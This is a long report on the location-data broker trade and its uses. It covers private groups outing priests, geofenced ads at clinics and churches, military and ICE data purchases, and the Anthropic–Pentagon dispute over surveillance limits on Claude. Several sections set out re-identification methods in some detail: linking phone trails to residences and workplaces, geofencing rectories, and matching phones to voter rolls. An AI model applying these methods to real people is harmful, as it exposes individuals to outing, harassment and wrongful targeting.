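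The parties settled before trial. The commissioners approved the deal 2–0, according to PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules* (2026), and Winmill signed it on 25 June. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) gave Kochava and the subsidiary that now runs its data business 90 days, until 23 September, to list sensitive places and to strip identifying details from old data they could not show people had agreed to share. They must also stop using location points from any supplier whose users' consent they cannot confirm. This rule gives protesters some protection, although the order does not list protests.

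Winmill has approved a separate class-action settlement that requires Kochava to change some of its practices. According to MediaPost's *Kochava Privacy Settlement Granted Final Approval*, the people whose data Kochava sold can still sue for money.

The orders bind only the companies named in them. *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026) reported on 30 October that little was stopping other companies from selling records of visits to places such as hospitals and abortion clinics. It described a San Diego leukaemia patient whose phone showed advertisements for fake cancer cures during appointments with his oncologist. He blamed location tracking, but his searches or other browsing could also have prompted the advertisements, and a patient has no easy way to find out which did.

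## Private groups that used location data to expose or target people

The priest whom the FTC mentioned in its cases against Mobilewalla and Gravy was general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, in effect the highest post open to an American cleric who is not a bishop. He resigned on 20 July 2021, the same day the Catholic news site The Pillar published *Pillar Investigates* (2021), which used commercial location data to accuse him of "serial sexual misconduct". Bennett Cyphers, an adviser to EFF, told Boorstein and Kelly (2023) of the Washington Post that this was the first case he had heard of in which a private group bought such data and used it against a specific person.

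### How The Pillar connected a phone to one man

The Pillar got its records from an unnamed data vendor and paid a consulting firm to authenticate them. The records covered two 26-week periods, one in 2018 and the other in 2019 and 2020. They identified each phone by a number and gave the time, place and app in use, but no names. One phone had sent signals from Grindr, a gay dating app, almost every day during parts of those three years.

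The Pillar compared that phone's positions with places where it knew the general secretary had been. The phone was regularly at the conference's headquarters and at the staff residence the conference owns, which narrowed the possible owners to the few people who worked at one and lived at the other. It was also at meetings he had attended in other cities. Colleagues might have made those trips too, but few other people would have visited two of the phone's other locations, a family property and a flat in his home town in Wisconsin where he had been listed as a resident. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four known points are usually enough to single out a trail, and The Pillar had more than four.

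The identification was correct. *Complaint for Damages* (Helmer, Friedman and Carr, 2024), from the lawsuit he later brought against Grindr, states that he joined the app in about 2017. Outsiders could not have confirmed the identification from the records, because The Pillar did not share them even with Grindr, which asked several times.

### What the records did not prove

The Pillar also reported that the phone had been at gay bars and private homes in several cities, and concluded that its owner was having sex. As Boorstein and Kelly point out, such data shows only when and where a dating app was active. It contains no messages and does not show whether anyone met. The visits make the conclusion more likely, but a phone located in a block of flats could be in any flat.

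Much of the article was about priests who had used dating apps to abuse minors, although The Pillar acknowledged it had no evidence that the general secretary had contacted any minors. His lawyers called the association a smear. Jennifer Haselberger, a canon lawyer, told Boorstein and Kelly that a priest does not break church law merely by having Grindr on his phone. Another canon lawyer said there was no automatic penalty but bishops had discretion.

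The priest lost his post before anyone had tested the evidence. The Pillar sent the bishops' conference written questions late on Sunday 18 July, and by Tuesday Archbishop José Gomez had told the bishops that the priest had resigned. The conference was due to hear The Pillar's findings that afternoon. Gomez's memo mentioned only "possible improper behavior" and a wish to avoid distraction. The conference said at the time that the priest had decided to resign. His lawyer later said the conference had asked him to, according to the Washington Post's *A priest sues Grindr after he was outed, his lawsuit says*. In 2022, after the priest had taken a long leave, his bishop appointed him to run a Wisconsin parish.

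### The Denver group and its reports to bishops

In March 2023 Boorstein and Kelly reported that a Denver non-profit, Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal, had spent at least $4 million on a project to find priests who used dating apps. The group had approached more than a dozen bishops. The $4 million figure came from an audio recording of the group's president, Jayd Henricks. The reporters also saw two reports prepared for bishops and interviewed two people with first-hand knowledge of the project, both of whom disapproved of it.

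The group's data covered 2018 to 2021 and came from brokers that had obtained it from advertising exchanges. Most of it was from Grindr, with some from three other gay apps and from OkCupid, which people of all sexualities use. The group looked for phones that spent several nights at a rectory, the house where a parish's priests live, or that used a dating app for several days running in a seminary or church office. It then tracked those phones to other places and checked the addresses against public information. Henricks took the results to bishops, who knew where their priests lived and could help identify the phones' owners.

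This method is weaker than the one The Pillar used. A phone that spends three nights at a rectory could belong to a guest or a priest's brother, and if three priests live there, a bishop may not know which of them owns it. Tracking the phone to other addresses could identify its owner, as family addresses did for The Pillar, but only if the phone had been somewhere linked to just one of the priests.

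The app companies' statements raise another doubt. Grindr says it stopped sharing locations in early 2020. OkCupid's owner says the app did not share precise locations in those years. Records from 2021 could have come from Growlr, a gay app that shared locations until 2022, but that would not explain the OkCupid data. A broker may have combined records from several companies under one advertising ID, with the app's name coming from one and the coordinates from another. In that case, a point in a rectory might not mean that anyone had opened a dating app there.

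Accounts conflict on whether the group supplied data to The Pillar. Boorstein and Kelly's two sources and Henricks's comments on the recording connected some of the men in the project to the general secretary's exposure. The general secretary's lawsuit alleges that the group bought his data and passed it on. Henricks told the Washington Post in 2024 that he had not shared information with The Pillar. Both accounts could be true if someone else involved in the project shared it.

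The general secretary is the only priest known to have lost a post because of the data. One of the two sources said that priests might miss promotions or retire early without learning why. A priest who did not know the data had been used against him could not correct the mistake if the phone belonged to someone else.

### The defence and the objections

In *Working for Church Renewal*, published the day before the Washington Post's investigation, Henricks (2023) defended the project as a service to a church that had failed to stop Theodore McCarrick, a former cardinal who had abused young men for decades. He wrote that the group had received "publicly available data, bought in the ordinary way", had followed privacy law, and had shared its findings only with "a handful of rectors and bishops". He added that the group had a policy of reporting any abuse of minors to the police, and had found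 none.

He is probably right that the purchase was legal, since no US privacy law prohibited the sale. But "publicly available" is a doubtful description of records that came from advertising exchanges, which forbid bidders to keep them for other purposes. The link to the abuse scandals is also weak. App records do not give the ages of the people a user meets, so the group could hardly have found abuse this way, and bishops can learn very little from the fact that it found none.

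Henricks wrote that the problem was broken celibacy among both straight and gay clergy. But a search that relies mostly on Grindr will mostly find gay priests, and Boorstein and Kelly's sources said that gay priests were the project's focus.

The best argument for exposing the general secretary is that his office made his conduct a matter of public interest. Gerald Murray, a New York priest and canon lawyer, told the reporters that a promise of celibacy is a public act, so the public has an interest in scandalous violations of it. The general secretary had also helped to coordinate the bishops' response to the abuse scandals. That would justify asking him questions, and perhaps reporting his answers, but evidence that he used an app still does not prove serial misconduct. The argument also does not apply to the ordinary priests in the Denver group's reports, who held no such office.

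A member of the bishops' conference told Boorstein and Kelly that Catholic teaching considers it a sin to damage someone's reputation without a valid reason, even by telling the truth. Their two sources objected that the project amounted to spying and would damage trust between priests and bishops.

The general secretary sued Grindr rather than the group or The Pillar, alleging that the company had concealed that his data could be sold. In April 2025 a Los Angeles judge sent the case to a private arbitrator, according to the Inquirer's *Catholic priest ordered to arbitrate claims against gay dating app Grindr* (2025). The judge found that the general secretary had agreed to arbitration when he pressed a button accepting the app's terms.

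### Advertisements for people who had been at Planned Parenthood

Other groups bought location data to target advertisements. The Veritas Society, a non-profit set up by the anti-abortion group Wisconsin Right to Life, hired the advertising agency Recrue Media to reach people who had visited reproductive health clinics. The campaign ran from November 2019 to the summer of 2022. US Senator Ron Wyden (2024) described the campaign in a letter to the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting and his staff's interviews.

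Recrue's employees used the website of the broker Near Intelligence to draw a line around each clinic's building and car park. Phones that had been inside the line then received the advertisements. Recrue's co-founder told Wyden's staff that it had done this for 600 Planned Parenthood locations in 48 states. The Veritas Society claimed to have delivered 14.3 million advertisements in Wisconsin alone in 2020, including on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. If each phone received 100 advertisements, they would have reached about 143,000 phones.

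The society described its audience as people who had visited abortion clinics. But Planned Parenthood also provides contraception and cancer screening, and a boundary drawn around the car park includes people who were not patients. The most serious harm is to people who were correctly identified, such as a woman who has told nobody about an abortion and whose partner sees the advertisements on her phone.

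Near's chief privacy officer told Wyden's staff that until the summer of 2022 the company had no technical controls to stop customers from targeting clinics. He also confirmed that Near had obtained its American location data without users' consent. Some of the data came from two advertising exchanges, which cut Near off for breaking their terms after the Journal contacted them about Near's sales to government contractors. If location data requires informed consent, as the FTC holds, the lack of consent undermines the defence that the data was lawfully sold.

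Near filed for bankruptcy in December 2023, after its board dismissed two executives over alleged fraud. The bankruptcy was unrelated to the advertisements, but it meant the company's stored data could be sold, and Wyden asked the FTC to make sure Near's data on Americans was destroyed.

### Advertisements for people who had been at Mass

CatholicVote, a conservative political group with no official link to the church, drew similar boundaries around parishes. *Practice of tracking Massgoers for political purposes gains scrutiny* (Sadowski, 2020) reports that the group's advertisements reached about 600,000 people across five Senate races in 2018. In Missouri, they called the Democratic senator, Claire McCaskill, who is Catholic, "anti-Catholic". She lost, and the group claimed to have played a decisive part in the result, but these figures can't confirm that.

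For the 2020 presidential election, the group also looked for new voters. Its president, Brian Burch, announced that it had identified 199,241 Catholics in Wisconsin who had been to church at least three times in 90 days, and that 91,373 of them were not registered to vote. The New York Times' *Trump's Digital Advantage Is Freaking Out Democratic Strategists* (2020) quotes both figures.

CatholicVote's unregistered share, 46%, may be much too high. To learn whether a phone's owner is registered, the group has to match the phone to a name and then find that name on the voter roll. If either step fails, a registered voter looks unregistered. The five vendors that Pew tested failed to find between 21% and 50% of people even when they had names and addresses. Churchgoers who were too young to vote or were not citizens would also have been missing from the roll.

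Inferring these people's politics required a further guess. Schlumpf's *Pro-Trump group targets Catholic voters using cellphone technology* reported that Burch expected 60–70% of them to "vote like a faithful Catholic". Regular Massgoers tend to be closer to church teaching on abortion and same-sex marriage, but Catholics as a whole were far more divided. Schlumpf cites a poll in which 55% of Catholics supported removing Donald Trump from office.

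A guess about how these people would vote could be wrong for many of them and still help Trump. If one in ten of the 91,373 had registered and voted, with 65% choosing Trump and the rest his opponent, he would have gained a net total of about 2,700 votes, an eighth of his 2016 margin of 22,748 in the state. With 55%, he would still have gained about 900.

Burch told Sadowski that CatholicVote was "no different than any other organization seeking to reach a specific audience". He said the data was anonymous and came only from phones whose owners had agreed to share their location with an app. He named no broker, only "the ad exchange". The claim of anonymity is hard to reconcile with the group's use of voter rolls, since it had to attach names to phones to find out who was registered, and with its plan to send people to knock on doors.

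John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, doubted that people knew they were sharing their churchgoing for political purposes. Laura Moy, a law professor at Georgetown, argued that people are less willing to disagree when they know their gatherings are being watched. After media reports about the practice in the second half of 2019, the bishops' communications committee began hearing from digital privacy experts. But CatholicVote used the practice again in the 2021 race for governor of Virginia, according to Fox News' *Virginia sheriff calls out Terry McAuliffe*.

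### A foreign ministry's plan for churches in the western United States

In September 2025 a new California firm, Show Faith by Works, registered as an agent of Israel's foreign ministry. Its filing (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) describes a plan to promote Israel to Christians through a travelling exhibition, outreach to pastors and phone advertisements aimed at churchgoers. The firm requested $3,258,961 and had already received $325,881 through Havas Media, an advertising company. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel wants to pay US pastors a stipend to spread the word*, the firm planned to draw virtual boundaries around every major church in four states during worship, then "track attendees" and keep sending them advertisements.

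The firm put the Christian population it was targeting at nearly 3.9 million, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *How this $3.2 million Israeli campaign will digitally target Arizona Christians*. JTA's *Israel to spend up to $4.1M to bolster support among Christians* reports a projection of 47 million ad views, about 12 per person. The draft budget for targeted media was $685,000, less than 18 cents per person.

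Chad Schnitger, who runs the firm, told Responsible Statecraft that this was ordinary marketing and a "1-way ad push" that sent no information to a foreign entity. The ministry may have received no information, but someone has to store a list of phones detected at a church to keep advertising to their owners after they leave. Texas Baptists have called for a ban on such targeting by foreign entities, according to the Baptist Standard's *Call to ban foreign entities from targeting churches*. One compared the practice to a government demanding a church's membership list.

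It is unclear whether the church advertisements ever ran. In November 2025, Shasta Scout's *Registered Israeli foreign agent has its eye on three churches in Redding* still described them as a proposal, and two of the three churches denied any involvement. The U.S. Department of Justice's register shows the firm was still filing campaign materials in June 2026, but the entries do not show whether phones in churches were targeted.

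### One name or thousands of phones

The Pillar had to identify one man correctly, and it could compare a single phone with many places already associated with him. Advertisers can tolerate many errors, so they have little reason to check individual names. The Denver group's approach was dangerous because it searched many phones, as an advertiser might, but gave bishops information that could end a particular priest's career.

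An advertisement sent to the wrong person is usually a nuisance, but a wrong accusation can lead to someone losing their job. Someone could also use the advertisers' lists to expose people, though, because the addresses where phones stay overnight would help identify the phones' owners. CatholicVote had already matched churchgoers to voter records. People on such a list may never find out that they are on it, whereas the general secretary at least learned what The Pillar had accused him of.

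Buyers outside the United States can get similar data. On 6 October 2026 the German news site netzpolitik.org reported that data that brokers had offered included more than a million phone locations in German churches, mosques, synagogues and community centres, according to Kathpress' *Recherche sieht Gefahr für Gläubige durch Handel mit Standortdaten*. One phone can produce many locations, so the number of people is smaller. The records also covered the offices of the Central Council of Jews and the Catholic bishops' conference, where a list of regular visitors would identify many of the staff.

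## US military purchases of personal data and the dispute with Anthropic

The American military buys data from the same market that supplied the Denver group and CatholicVote. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command, which directs commando units, had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The command had also bought data from other consumer apps with millions of users in the United States. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, an article on the national security law site Just Security, lists this alongside other purchases. In 2021 the New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's spy service, received location data aggregated from smartphones, including phones in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for access to a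 database of internet traffic that gains more than 100 billion records a day, some of which include browsing history or the contents of communications.

If the prayer-app data kept the app's name, as Mobilewalla's data did, Special Operations Command could have made a list of phones that probably belonged to Muslims. The purchase alone does not show that anyone did this. The Pentagon admits it buys commercial data, but it has not said how much and has given only very general reasons.

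Critics worry partly because the military has collected information on Americans' politics before. During the Vietnam War, the Army ran a programme called CONUS Intel (CONUS means the continental United States), which watched and infiltrated civil rights, anti-war and women's liberation groups. It had about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. The recent purchases differ because they covered everyone who used certain apps, and the reports do not describe anyone searching that data for activists.

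### Who decides that purchased data is sensitive

The 2022 ODNI report, written by outside advisers, found that intelligence agencies were collecting more and more commercial data, including location data, but that the intelligence community as a whole still did not know how much it was collecting, of what kinds, or what its agencies did with it. The public learned this only in June 2023, when ODNI released part of the report in response to a freedom-of-information request, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023). Reason's *Intelligence Services Evade 4th Amendment by Paying for Your Data* quotes the advisers' warning that unrestricted access could increase the agencies' power in ways that "may exceed our constitutional traditions". The advisers also warned that agencies might use information for purposes other than the one they collected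 it for.

Some of what the agencies buy has little to do with individuals. Nextgov's *Spy agencies must craft safeguards for using sensitive commercial data, ODNI says* (2024) mentions weather data and computer logs. The framework ODNI issued in May 2024 therefore makes each agency decide which of its datasets are sensitive. According to Just Security, a dataset is sensitive if it contains a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans, or more than a trivial volume of information about their activities that establishes a "pattern of life" over an extended period. The framework suggests several protections for such data, including limits on who can search it, written justification and approval, and deleting details about Americans, but the agency chooses which to apply.

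This leaves a lot open to interpretation. Suppose an agency buys five million phone trails from a foreign city, and 2,000 of them belong to visiting Americans. One official could decide that the volume isn't substantial because the share is only 0.04%, while another could decide that 2,000 people is plenty. If the trails cover three months, the purchase should meet the pattern-of-life test anyway, but an agency that bought the data a week at a time might conclude otherwise.

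The framework calls for extra care with political opinions and religious beliefs, but Just Security criticizes it for not listing location tracking as sensitive. Some discretion is unavoidable because a fixed list would soon be out of date. The weakness is that the agency that wants the data also judges how sensitive it is.

ODNI later replaced the May 2024 text with a formal policy, ICPM 504 (01), and amended it in February 2025, according to the policy tracker *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*. The policy requires yearly reports within the government and to Congress, and a public report every two years.

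The first public report came out in September 2026. Justin Sherman, the data-broker expert who spoke to The Record, describes it as short. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, writes that it contains new statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy and some information about how they use it and what they spend. He wants Congress to make federal law enforcement agencies disclose their purchases too. The report covers only the intelligence community, an official group of 18 organisations that includes the DIA but not Special Operations Command, so a purchase like the one from the prayer app might not appear in it.

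ODNI has also been working on a single system through which spy agencies would use purchased data, according to contract documents described in The Intercept's *Spy Agencies Are Getting a One-Stop Shop*. Such a system could make it easier to count purchases and log searches. It would also make it easier to combine one broker's location points with another's browsing records, which together reveal more about a person than either alone.

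### A contract clause and a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A dispute followed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out its history, most of which the parties do not contest, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

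Anthropic's terms of use for Claude were looser for the Pentagon than for the public. Pentagon staff could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans" or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had it. If an analyst had broken the surveillance rule, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone told it.

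In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Over the following months Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

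Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping the surveillance limit. It said AI enabled kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", so obeying the law would not provide enough protection. It also said Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This could happen even to a well-meaning analyst searching for a foreign suspect in a dataset that also contained Americans.

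On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered staff to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the supply chain label implies that Claude is a danger, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

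Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

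In his memo justifying the decision, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said the second point referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission each time it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. If that account is right, the Pentagon's worry was reasonable, because a commander would not want to have to call a supplier during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the two restrictions.

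In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to Just Security, some of them, including OpenAI, have said their deals ban mass domestic surveillance. How much these bans protect people depends on whether they cover data the government has bought. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

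### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin blocked the government's actions while the case went ahead. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* described the case as part of "an important public debate" that the court did not need to settle. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

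The law in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect, but said it could no longer trust Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that this was unlawful retaliation for criticism, and that the law did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

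The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under a 2018 law on supply chain security. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision. It weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the law covered.

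The two rulings do not directly conflict because the cases concerned different laws, but the judges took very different views of the government's reasons. Lin struck down the wide ban on contractors, and the appeals court let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings by smaller panels in three major cases since 2018.

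Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may run a language model over purchased data. Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and nobody disputes this. Even if Anthropic wins everything it has asked for, the Pentagon can use another company's model for the work Anthropic refused to allow.

### Whether analysing purchased records counts as surveillance

The Pentagon's chief technology officer has said that no contractual limit is needed, because the law and Pentagon policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. According to Just Security, the Pentagon does not count its large purchases of data as mass domestic surveillance, and the government reasons that buying records does not compel anyone to hand them over. Amodei also says that the government can currently buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant,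 and that AI could turn these scattered, individually harmless records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and for huge numbers of people.

The argument for leaving limits to the law works only if the law already forbids everything the contract would, and in that case the Pentagon would give up no legitimate activity by accepting the contract's limit. If Amodei is right that the purchases are legal, "any lawful use" appears to include feeding the records to a model, and the assurance about illegal surveillance doesn't cover them. Courts have not settled whether the Constitution requires a warrant for such purchases.

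The two sides can both claim to oppose mass surveillance because they mean different things by it. Four invented tasks show where the meanings separate:

| Task | Surveillance if it means compelled collection | Surveillance if it means profiling Americans in bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Order a phone company to hand over a city's call records | Yes | Yes |
| Buy a year of phone locations for an American city and store them | No | Arguable |
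| Have a model list the people in that data who probably attend anti-war meetings | No | Yes |
| Buy the phone trail of one foreign officer | No | No |

Only the third task produces a list of people sorted by belief, and the Pentagon's definition leaves it out. Just Security argues that the result should decide the matter, however the government got the data. That test is sensible for the third task but less helpful for the second, where an agency holds the data but has not yet analysed it. Someone would also still have to decide how many people count as "mass".

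The same vagueness weakens Anthropic's clause. The words "mass surveillance of Americans" do not settle whether a search for 200 protesters in one city is covered, and a company and a government agency would probably answer differently. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) was written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses makes it uncertain whether a vital system will be available. Hegseth and Trump argued more broadly that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the military operates.

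That is a good argument against letting a supplier make the rules, but it assumes that someone else is making them, and Congress has considered limits on government purchases of sensitive data but has not passed them. A contract is a poor substitute for a law because the customer can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon has done.

Anthropic's limit also protects only Americans. Its terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, so they would not by themselves have stopped an analyst from using it to study the foreign users of a Muslim prayer app.

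### What a language model would add

Intelligence agencies were combining purchased records long before they had language models. Platforms such as Gotham, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, help analysts combine datasets and work out a person's routines and contacts. Older tools of this kind typically depended on a shared identifier, such as a name or phone number, and analysts had to sort the information into categories first. A language model can combine records without a shared identifier or prior sorting.

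An analyst could ask a model to list the people in a dataset who are likely to join a protest against immigration raids or organise an anti-abortion rally. CONUS Intel had about 67 files for each agent. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per person to identify forum users. At that rate, covering 100,000 people would cost $100,000 to $400,000 and need hardly any agents. This is only a rough guide to how far the cost has fallen, because the estimate excludes the price of the data and writing a file on someone is a different task from identifying them.

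The list would contain mistakes, and the model's stated confidence could make them harder to notice. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. This is compatible with the finding that GPT-4o's most confident guesses about party were its most accurate, because a model can rank its guesses well and still overstate how likely they are to be right. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 names, but only 60% of them are correct. An analyst would expect 100 mistakes, but the list would contain 400. An official may also fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. People wrongly named could face extra checks at the border or end up on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

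Just Security presents this kind of sorting as a risk and gives no example of an agency doing it. The purchases and the Pentagon's use of language models are documented, but it is not publicly established that any agency has used a language model on purchased data to sort Americans by belief.

The military's foreign intelligence rules might not keep such a search out of domestic politics. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, lets the Pentagon collect information about foreign organisations and terrorists. Once the government labels a foreign group as terrorist, it can investigate Americans with even a slight connection to it. Trump's 2025 memorandum on domestic terrorism, NSPM-7, called for investigating organisations and funders because of the supposedly anti-fascist views they support, including "anti-American", "anti-capitalist" and "anti-Christian" ones.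 Just Security sees the memorandum as a way to target opponents of the administration.

On 5 June 2026 the administration also replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Biden memorandum had covered purchased data but left agencies to decide when to apply many of its safeguards. The new one requires agencies to use AI in keeping with the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law. It does not explain how, and left governance and safeguards to a policy framework due in September 2026. If, as Amodei says, the law allows agencies to buy the data, requiring them to follow privacy law does little to protect the people whose data they buy.

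Safeguards for a language model would also have to work differently from ODNI's policy on purchased data. That policy has agencies judge a dataset mainly by what it contains when they buy it. An official could reasonably treat a collection of pseudonymous posts about cars and films as low-risk, even though a model might infer the writers' politics and identify some of them. A rule for language models would have to cover the questions analysts ask and require a record of them for someone outside the agency to check.

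## Immigration agencies, the FBI and the monitoring of protest

Immigration agencies and the FBI buy the same kind of data as the military, but they work mainly inside the United States and can arrest the people whose phones they find. In February 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) were buying phone location data. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) looked for phones in unusual places along the Mexican border. *Inside ICE’s Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods* (Cox, 2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, used the data to help identify immigrants whom it later arrested.

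### Venntel, Babel Street and the records released in 2022

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) requested the agencies' records and, in December 2020, sued to get them. The files it published in 2022 show that DHS had spent millions of dollars on access to phone locations from Venntel and Babel Street, according to the ACLU's *New Records Detail DHS Purchase and Use*. Venntel, the Gravy Analytics subsidiary that sold to governments, told ICE that it collected locations from more than 250 million devices. CBP released spreadsheets with a small part of the data it had bought. They held about 113,654 location points from one area of the Southwest over three days in 2018, or 26 a minute, according to The Verge Today.

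Some DHS employees acknowledged in internal briefing papers at the time that legal and privacy reviews had "not always kept pace" with the technology, and the department temporarily halted every project that used Venntel's data because of unanswered privacy and legal questions, according to Security Magazine. ICE's lawyers relied on the third-party doctrine, the US rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. They reasoned that a phone's owner could always delete the app or turn off location sharing.

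In a February 2020 email that ICE (2022) later released, an employee wrote that Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), ICE's criminal investigations branch, did not record how many investigations the data had supported or how many people it might have identified.

In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that ICE, CBP and the Secret Service had all broken the law in using commercial location data, partly because they lacked adequate rules for it. One CBP official had tracked the locations of coworkers. The inspector general recommended that ICE stop using the data until it had the necessary approvals. ICE refused, saying the data could "fill knowledge gaps and produce investigative leads that might otherwise remain hidden". CBP told the inspector general that it did not plan to renew its contracts. In January 2024 ICE said that it had stopped buying the data, according to *ICE to Buy Tool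 that Tracks Locations* (Cox, 2025).

### What ICE has bought since 2025

ICE resumed buying location data in September 2025, this time from Penlink, a Nebraska company that has sold wiretap software to police since the 1980s. Penlink merged in 2023 with Cobwebs Technologies, an Israeli firm founded by former members of Israeli special forces and intelligence units, and now sells two Cobwebs products. Tangles searches social media and the rest of the web, and Webloc, a separately licensed add-on, searches phone locations.

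The order was worth $1,972,250 and rose to $2,284,750 when ICE bought more licences in December. It ran until 24 September 2026, and Penlink was the only bidder. *70CMSD25P00000138* (2025), the order's entry on the contract-tracking site HigherGov, describes it as covering "cobweb and tangles licenses" for gathering open-source information in criminal investigations. The description does not mention Webloc or phone locations, so a reader would probably think that ICE had bought a tool for searching websites. Cox found Webloc mentioned in a separate, redacted document justifying the choice of Penlink, in which ICE wrote that the company processes "billions of daily location signals from hundreds of millions of mobile devices".

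ICE considered Venntel and Babel Street but rejected both because it wanted one product for location and social media data. It reasoned that analysts who combined the two by hand were more likely to miss "connections between online behaviors and physical movements". That is a reasonable concern in a smuggling case, but it also means ICE paid specifically to be able to link what people post with where they go.

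ICE bought the licences for HSI's intelligence office, to support investigations of cross-border crime. Cox cites figures from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, showing that 90% of HSI had been diverted to immigration enforcement. The licences may therefore be used for more than their stated purpose.

In April 2026 ICE forecast a follow-on contract worth $10 million to $20 million, running to July 2031, according to HigherGov's *PenLink* (2026). Over five years that is $2 million to $4 million a year, so ICE may pay about the same as now or nearly twice as much. Webloc was still among ICE's tools in mid-October, according to Wriston and Barragán's *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (2026).

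Wriston and Barragán write mainly about a different Penlink system, which DHS intends to buy without competitive bidding. It would store wiretaps, call records, emails and financial records, and agents could ask an AI assistant about them in plain English. ICE requires a log of every use of the assistant. It is unclear from the notice whether Webloc's data will go into the system.

### From an area on a map to a list of people

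*Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, is the fullest published account of Webloc. It draws on contracts, a leaked proposal to the police of El Salvador and other technical documents, mostly from 2021 to 2023. Cox's description is based on newer material and matches Citizen Lab's account of Webloc's main functions.

An analyst draws a rectangle, circle or polygon on a map and chooses a period. Webloc lists the phones it recorded there, with the number of days each one visited and how long it usually stayed. The analyst can pick a phone and see its route, including where it spends nights and working days. Another search finds phones that were in two or more areas. In one example from the El Salvador proposal, a search for phones that had been in chosen parts of both Italy and Romania returned 1,433 location records. The proposal describes identifying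 the person behind a device as vital, and suggests sending "ground forces" to places connected with a suspect.

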